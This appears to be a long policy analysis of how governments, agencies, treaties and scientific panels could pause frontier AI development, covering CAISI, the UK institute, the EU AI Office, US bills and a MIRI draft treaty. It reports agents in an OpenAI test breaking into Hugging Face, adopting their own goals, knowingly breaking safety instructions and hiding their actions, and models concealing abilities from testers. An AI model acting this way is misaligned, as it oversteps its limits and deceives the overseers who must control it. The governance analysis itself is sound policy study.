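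Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the blocking power despite "many huge problems" because he has even less faith in companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

### From one model to every developer

None of this yet gives an agency the power to pause every developer. Suppose an evaluator finds that developer A's new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on. Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency could sue to keep A from releasing it. But developers B and C have passed their evaluations, so the agency can't act against them if it isn't allowed to rely on its own view of risk.

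For a general pause, Congress would have to let the agency stop B on evidence about A. The law would need a trigger that concerns a class of models, such as a finding that a training method common to all three developers produces models that hide their abilities from testers. It would also have to define "similar", which Alaga and Schuett left open. When the FAA finds a dangerous defect in a part, it can ground every aircraft that contains the part, including those of airlines that have never had an accident. But engineers can list those aircraft, and it is much harder to list the AI models that share a hidden tendency.

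The order would have to apply to every developer on the same day. If the agency had to sue each one separately, one developer might stop three months before another and lose its customers to that competitor. Anthropic's provisional order could solve this if Congress allowed a single order to cover all developers. The pause would lapse after, say, 30 days unless a court upheld it. The order would also have to cover training, as Amodei proposed in November, because the June remedies concern only deployment.

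B would need a way to end its pause that doesn't depend on A. The agency could let B resume work once B had shown that its own model lacked the fault.

The agency would also have to learn of the danger in time. Anthropic's framework gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If those 15 days had started with OpenAI's internal warning on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, nine days before OpenAI told the public. But the framework counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, lists loss of control without that condition.

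An agency might also halt all developers' releases without declaring a pause. In June the government complained that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic was objecting to the standard, but its reply also shows how much power a model-by-model regulator could have. If no developer can build a model that resists every such attack, an agency that requires this will stop all releases by refusing each model, though developers would still be free to train. Anthropic's own framework would have the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration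 whether rival companies should expect similar treatment.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The obvious agency to hold an American blocking power is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office inside the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. No statute sets out its duties. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

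CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Thomas proposes paying engineers at a FINRA-style body about $1 million each. At that salary, CAISI's budget would cover about 15 people and leave nothing for computers. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a committee ceiling currently allows. The staff is small but strong, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

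CAISI's expertise hasn't given it much influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department acted in June, and that its findings made little difference. The decision came out of a struggle among people who could influence the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Congress could give CAISI a blocking power without protecting it from this kind of interference.

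Meanwhile, the administration has built a review system on weaker legal foundations. The June executive order told several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes it as formally voluntary but more far-reaching than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a licensing system in practice. The administration hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

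The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examines a framework under which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead. The critique concludes that the framework's protection depends on CAISI's capacity. If five developers submit models in the same month and CAISI has the staff to test two, the other three can be released untested. Several of the framework's duties also depend on the term "severe risk", which it doesn't define. The critique compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident.

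Congress could reverse the default by barring developers from selling a model until CAISI has finished testing it. Understaffing at CAISI would then delay releases across the industry. A government that wanted to pause releases could do so by underfunding CAISI, without having to show that any model was dangerous.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in 2023 and runs it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament gives it powers over developers. They let it test their models by agreement, but it cannot demand access to a model or stop work on one.

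The British institute is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, which would put it somewhat under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times as many. The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A warning from its testers could therefore reach the top of government quickly, but ministers would have to persuade an American company to stop or look for the power to make it stop in some other law.

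Even the institute's access may depend partly on the US government. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

### The EU AI Office and the power to recall a model

The European Union has gone furthest in law toward creating such an agency. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which funds it from its own budget. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some work on the most advanced models. Its authority comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to companies that supply models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

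A case can begin with the Act's scientific panel, which can have up to 60 independent experts under the Commission's rules. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include a contact at the company, the facts, and the panel's reasons. It doesn't oblige anybody to stop work, and the Commission can also open a case without one.

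After an alert, the Commission informs a board of member-state representatives and can then investigate through the AI Office. It can demand documents from the company. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to look into a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, including panel members. The company must give the evaluators access through its API or other technical means, which can include source code.

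The office may next open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Otherwise, it can request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

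Companies have had duties under this part of the Act since 2 August 2025. The panel's alerts and the Commission's powers to investigate, restrict and fine began only on 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the EU market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short to show how it will use them.

The Commission would have two large handicaps as a pause authority. First, the Act deals with one company at a time, so an alert about A's model wouldn't stop B or C. The Commission would have to open a case against each company and justify each restriction. Second, the restrictions would apply only to the European market. The Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on sale, so all three could carry on training in California and selling to Americans. The fine is also capped, at $3 billion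 for a company with a turnover of $100 billion, and a developer close to a valuable breakthrough might decide to pay it.

### Bills that would let the US government stop models

The Great American AI Act, the draft that would license auditors, relied on civil penalties that the attorney general would seek in court, and it required referrals in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its plan to override state AI laws for three years left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. In July, its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since revised that bill without his formal support.

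By early December, there were three proposals to create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and rank the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, as the strongest. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The table also includes Anthropic's October draft. The last column is an inference from how each power works.

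| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could stop | How it might reach every developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model, with emergency orders to halt | Common limits on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release without prior approval | Withholding approval from everybody |
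| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | A separate case against each model |
| Anthropic's October draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Release or use that poses an imminent risk above set levels of harm | A separate case against each model |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving an agency power over the whole industry. It would allow CAISI to make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which in effect would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. If CAISI set the growth limit close to zero for every developer, the result would be hard to distinguish from a pause. A developer would surely argue in court that Congress had authorised CAISI to slow development but not to stop it.

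The bill's emergency power looks narrower. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing it as "targeted" authority to stop dangerous models when they pose a serious and immediate danger. That suits a case like A's, which involves a particular model, but fits B's badly, because the agency would only suspect that B's model had the same fault. Hashim and colleagues point out that the commerce secretary would get the emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the testing system that is supposed to supply the evidence.

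The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could stop all releases by approving none, but the requirement would not stop companies from training new models or using them in-house.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would also make reviews compulsory. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a developer that deployed one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill hasn't become law. The sponsors of all these measures will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, because any bill that hasn't passed when this one ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

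### Whether the tester should also give the orders

There is a reasonable case for giving an AI safety institute no enforcement powers. Developers show the British institute their unreleased models because it finds faults they want to fix and can't punish them for those faults. If the same testers could halt a company's work, its lawyers would sit in on every meeting, and its engineers would stop voluntarily raising concerns.

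A law making access compulsory would deal with outright refusal, but the agency would still need developers' goodwill, because testing also depends on help that is difficult to compel. A might hand over its model as the law requires without mentioning the software tools its own engineers use to get the best results. If the agency's testers used cruder tools and the model failed to break into any of their networks, the agency could declare it safe. The test would have missed a dangerous capability even though A had obeyed the law.

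Some current proposals would make that harder. An embedded evaluator would see which tools A's engineers use. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report concerns and penalise misleading statements about evaluations. It would also treat giving evaluators too little time or access as a violation in itself, for which the agency could seek a ban on further releases. A developer would then gain nothing by stalling, but only if the evaluator knows something is missing.

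Neither the British body nor CAISI can halt developers, yet the same developers credited the British body with finding vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Something other than power must explain the difference, most likely money and staff, so the British record doesn't prove that developers cooperate only with bodies that can't halt them.

Separating testing from the power to block releases would help a little. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI's evaluators would test models and the commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release, so the testers themselves wouldn't be threatening to close a company's project. But developers would know where the results were going, as they already do from the June order against Anthropic. A company that fears the government has reason to be guarded with any government tester, whatever the tester's own powers. A legal duty to cooperate would at least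 apply to its competitors as well.

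## An international authority that binds developers through their governments

Even the strongest American bill would leave developers in other countries free to continue. Suppose a fourth developer, D, trains frontier models in China. If an American agency finds a dangerous fault in A's model and halts A, B and C, D can keep working, even though its models may have the same fault. The Chinese government could halt D itself, but it has little reason to trust a finding by a rival's Commerce Department. Supporters of an international authority therefore want an international body to decide when a pause is needed, and the main AI powers to agree in advance to act on its findings.

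Governments would sign a treaty and then pass laws requiring their own developers to obey the authority's rulings. After the United States ratified the treaty banning chemical weapons, for example, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made American companies comply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a long international halt, have drafted a full treaty. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites as precedents both the 1998 law and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals that followed the Montreal Protocol.

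### How long the United States could pause alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They took the figure from comparisons by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. If the estimate still holds, a two-month pause would use up a third of the American lead, and a one-year pause would leave the Chinese company about six months ahead. The estimate is a year old, and one strong release from either side could change a gap this small.

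The gap might take longer than six months to close during a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies learn partly from American ones, by training on the outputs of American models and potentially by stealing algorithms. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to copy, though their own research would continue.

The same group illustrates how much a country could achieve alone. It supposes that a full-speed race from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Strict American regulation that still kept the country ahead of China might cut this to around 40%. The numbers are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a national rule would be badly inadequate. The group recommends starting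 with domestic regulation and moving to international pacing as early as possible.

A deal between only the United States and China would also lose its effect over time. Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years, so they want nearly every country to join.

### What governments, OpenAI and campaigners have asked for

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the number of countries had reached 21 a day later. The leaders want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating"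 an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

If A's model crossed such a threshold, the institution could call a meeting. The governments attending would then have to decide whether to stop anyone, using whatever powers their own laws gave them.

The countries with the most relevant powers might not take part. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the leaders behind the appeal see Washington as reluctant to address the risks. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told its reporters he hears the American president saying that only beating China matters. Canada's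 prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, a role that could range from giving advice to setting binding limits.

OpenAI published its own plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on the same day as the appeal. It calls for common measurements, shared incident-reporting procedures, and a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, with the United States in the lead. The standards would also cover recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026).

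Two days later, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that common standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also said that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). An outside judge could turn that condition into a pause by rejecting every developer's case. But Altman assured the Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, which leaves the decision with OpenAI.

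Nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But each developer would operate its own mechanism, and the declaration gives no outside body the right to order a shutdown. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

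Campaigners want to go much further and halt frontier AI worldwide, a demand made in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would stop work without a body first having to find a dangerous model and declare a trigger. Governments would still have to enforce it, and somebody would have to define frontier AI and decide when work could restart. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence left open the question of when to restart.

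### The MIRI draft agreement

Fortune reported in July that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. The MIRI draft, an example of what such a deal might involve, aims to prevent superintelligence until the world can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. It could add members later. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would run the system day to day, and either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

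The draft bans any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Thomas's FINRA-style body would cover only models trained with a hundred times as much computation, so the ban would stop frontier training at every developer on the first day. Developers could still run existing models but could modify them only through limited further training. For any new run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, they would have to report the run, hand over the code and data for inspection, and use only approved methods. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

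The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A fixed limit on computation would therefore allow stronger models every year unless governments also stopped the research that improves the algorithms. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses could get exemptions.

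Within these limits, if the technical body saw worrying abilities or behaviour in a permitted run, it could halt that run or a whole class of runs until it judged them safe. Suppose A and D are each training a permitted model by the same method, and A's model starts hiding its abilities from inspectors. The technical body could stop both runs at once, even though D's model has shown no fault. The American and Chinese governments would have to make their developers obey. Either government can keep a run from starting, but either can also veto a pause, as China might if it thought the order was a pretext for slowing D.

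To check compliance, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would move the chips to declared sites or monitor them in place. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so an owner of a smaller, undeclared cluster couldn't easily train a banned model. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the computations to check owners' descriptions of them. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

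A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed by consensus, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own soil. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both use their intelligence services to look for violations, and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

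A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then rule that the government had broken the agreement, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. Because the Council must decide by consensus, either of its two founders could block a ruling against itself or any other country.

The draft relies on force in such cases. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort. The member wouldn't need the Council's permission, but it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the action. The Council would review the action afterwards, though the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

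The draft's strongest pause power may be in its rules for changing limits. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. One official could therefore pause almost all training worldwide for a month by lowering the limits far enough. Permanent amendments need only the Council's consensus, and other members can only make recommendations. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters in the process.

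### How the International Atomic Energy Agency differs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. The agency cannot shut down a reactor itself. If its inspectors find that a country is hiding material, its board of member states can report the country to the UN Security Council, which then decides whether to impose sanctions.

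North Korea shows how little a correct finding can achieve. The agency demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons programme despite Security Council sanctions. Iran's nuclear programme has led to sanctions, a cyberattack on its centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American airstrikes. Governments chose all of these measures, and the inspectors could only supply evidence.

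MIRI's technical body would have more authority than the IAEA because it could order a pause directly. But if a government refused to enforce the order, it would again be up to other governments to apply pressure or force. The institution proposed in September would be closer to the IAEA, since it would help with verification and leave the response to states.

The draft MIRI agreement would also require more of the strongest countries than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons while others promised not to acquire any. The MIRI agreement would make the United States and China stop first and admit each other's inspectors. It would also have to work better than the treaty, which many people consider a success even though four more countries now have nuclear weapons, because Scher and colleagues think a single country building superintelligence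 could be as bad as a nuclear war.

### Whether such an authority could work

The draft gives the United States and China vetoes, so they would mostly avoid having to accept rulings by others, which sceptics doubt they would ever do. Britain, France, Japan and India would have to obey a Council on which they have no seat. Scher and colleagues would reward members with access to chips and deny it to countries that stay out, and the Council could offer seats to states with enough leverage.

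It would be harder to persuade the United States to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues concede their plan requires. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but optimistically expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that the two governments held talks shortly before OpenAI released its standards plan. But even after a summer of serious incidents, neither signed the September appeal or the Paris Declaration.

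The vetoes might persuade the United States and China to join, but they could also deadlock the authority. How much that matters depends on whether developers are already stopped when the deadlock occurs. Under MIRI's proposal, a ban on large training runs would already be in force, so a deadlocked Council would leave frontier developers stopped. If an authority can act only after a dangerous finding, deadlock lets developers continue. The UN Security Council would have this problem if it tried to order a pause, because the United States and China each have a veto there too. A treaty could instead let a technical finding start a short pause that ends early only if both governments agree.

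The delay would come mainly from negotiating the treaty. Once it was in force, its technical body could act at once, and the draft sets deadlines of hours or days. But START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, which is far too long to wait when a lead is perhaps six months. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with easier steps, such as secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident hotline that the United States and China are working towards would be one of these steps.

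Verification looks feasible for the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 would be much harder to find. Chips that could reliably enforce limits remotely may be two to five years away, so until then inspectors would have to be on site. Military data centres would need special arrangements, which a rival might see as a loophole.

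Checking what developers do with finished models is harder still. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to advance AI research much on their own. It says that if models could automate that research, a treaty would need more invasive controls on their use. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code. A treaty signed today would therefore need inspectors who could tell whether a model was answering customers or designing its successor, without exposing private conversations or military secrets. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban because those tests were hard to detect. An AI treaty with a similar gap would stop large training runs but let AI-driven research continue inside the companies.

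## Whether scientific panels should call for a halt

The Chinese government might take a finding about A's model more seriously from an international group of scientists, some of them Chinese, than from an American agency. Two such groups already assess the evidence on advanced AI for governments. Both have to stay neutral on policy, so neither can recommend or order a pause.

### The two panels

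The older group writes the International AI Safety Report. The British government announced the project at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Bengio has the final say over the text. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the report can note any remaining dissent, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* forbids policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. In the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Bengio's team finds that testing models before release has become harder because models more often recognise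 that they are being tested.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provide for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and assess existing research on non-military AI. The secretary-general proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

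Secretary-General António Guterres picked the panel's first 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The United States objected that the selection wasn't transparent and said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese members. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

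The panel must produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss what to do about the findings.

In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make serious decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. The panel also finds that developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define these thresholds themselves and nobody outside checks them. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

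On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It concluded that stopping the agents that time does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable ones. The panel attributed the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

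This finding by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes close to one that could justify stopping some developers on evidence about another, but the panel didn't call for a halt. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers.

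### Describing the evidence and leaving the decision to governments

Bengio and Ressa defended the lack of recommendations in the panel's July report when they presented it. The US government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models the night before, and an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations wasn't the panel's role, according to a UN transcript. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing.

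A good argument against scientific panels calling for a halt is that the decision depends on more than facts. Two scientists might agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about stopping it, because one of them cares more about the medicines it could help discover. Scientific training helps them estimate the risk but gives them no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Calling for a halt could also threaten the survival of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027, and might not renew it if the panel had demanded a halt against the wishes of powerful governments.

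Critics reply that even a description is not neutral. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the July report hides who is responsible for AI by defining it without mentioning the people who build it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so the break-in was a corporate failure and the law should treat it as one.

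This disagreement affects whether a general pause is justified. If OpenAI's security was careless, the remedy is to sue or stop OpenAI, but if shared training methods were at fault, there is a case for stopping every developer. The panel named both causes and did not recommend a general pause, but it gave more weight to training, which made the case for one look stronger.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked under a similar rule since 1988. Its scientists assess climate research in cycles of roughly five to seven years and don't recommend policies. Delegates from its 195 member governments then have to approve each line of the summary for policymakers by consensus. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the underlying report, but delegates can remove accurate material they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

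Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dispute the science later, since its own delegates accepted every sentence. But it would also rule out any finding that pointed to a halt, because an American delegate could strike out the sentence about A's model and a Chinese delegate could strike out the one about D's.

The UN's AI panel avoids this because its findings need no UN review or approval. It can publish faster and more bluntly than the IPCC, though governments that never approved the text will find it easier to ignore. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a middle course. An advisory council could have amended the annual report if two-thirds of its members agreed on each change, so no single government could have blocked a sentence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape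 Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

An AFP journalist challenged the co-chairs, saying that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science and it hadn't worked. Bengio answered that scientists can campaign outside the panel, as he and Ressa do, while the Global Dialogue works out policy. That division of labour suits a problem that develops over decades, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous model might be finished next month.

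### Declaring that a threshold has been crossed

A panel could go beyond describing the evidence and still leave the choice of policy to others. Governments would agree on a threshold beforehand, such as the earlier example of a model breaking into at least three of ten well-defended networks unaided. When a model seemed to have crossed it, the panel would examine the evidence and announce whether it had. Governments or developers would then take the steps they had agreed on.

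The advantage is that politicians make the value judgment before anyone knows whose model will fail, and scientists answer a narrower question later. A panel with this role could have settled in July whether OpenAI had crossed the "critical" threshold in its own safety policy.

The September appeal led by Norway and Finland comes closest to endorsing this role. For an institution to convene states when models cross capability thresholds, someone must certify that a model has crossed one, but the leaders don't say who. The EU's scientific panel can already send an alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission decides how to respond.

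Climate policy has a threshold with no set consequence for crossing it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The year 2024 was the first calendar year above that level, but the goal refers to a long-term average, so scientists couldn't declare it missed based on one year. Even when they can, the agreement won't require any country to take a specific action, such as closing a coal plant.

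The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure with more formal effects. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The director-general can then convene an emergency committee, drawn from a standing roster of experts, to advise on whether it is one. The director-general makes the final decision. Declaring an emergency allows the director-general to issue nonbinding temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

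But others can attach consequences to a WHO declaration. Before the 2009 swine flu outbreak, several European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a flu pandemic. When the director-general declared one that June, after consulting the committee, the contracts took effect. Frontier developers could write a pause into their contracts in the same way, so that a panel's declaration would oblige them all to stop even though the panel had no power over them. The 2009 pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of raising a false alarm that profited vaccine makers. A panel whose declaration stopped a whole industry should expect at least as much suspicion after a mistake.

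The committee's later record is mixed. It met on COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split, so the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. A week later the committee met again and he declared an emergency. Many governments then did little for weeks, while others restricted travel against the committee's advice. In July 2022 the committee divided nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, and Tedros declared one anyway. The procedure can produce a decision within days, but when experts disagree about a borderline case, one person has to decide.

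The WHO can also draw on independent evidence more easily than an AI panel could, because laboratories in different countries can sequence a virus and compare their results. An AI panel would need the unreleased model and its test logs, which only the developer can hand over, and the developer may lose billions of dollars if the panel finds against it.

A more basic problem is that an automatic pause makes the panel's declaration effectively an order, so the scientists will still face the political pressure that Bengio wants to avoid. Fixing the threshold beforehand limits this pressure because members can point to a published rule. This protects them most when the threshold is a test with a countable result, and much less when it is a phrase such as "loss of human control", which leaves room for judgment and therefore for lobbying.

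### Calling for a halt

The most ambitious role for a panel would be to recommend, based on the evidence, that developers stop. Governments could still refuse. Neither panel wants this role and no prominent institution backs it, though many scientists have called for a halt as individuals. In 2023, for example, Bengio signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

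Two days after his panel's brief came out, Yoshua Bengio proposed that governments license frontier AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Such experts could pause the whole industry by rejecting every developer's safety case, but Bengio didn't propose giving either of his panels that power.

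One argument for letting a panel call for a halt is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN panel. A minister in such a country who reads findings about deceptive agents may have no idea whether they justify a halt, and the people who could explain this have promised not to. Ressa told journalists that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to louder voices. If most panel members privately thought a halt was necessary, a list of neutral options would mislead readers about how worried they were.

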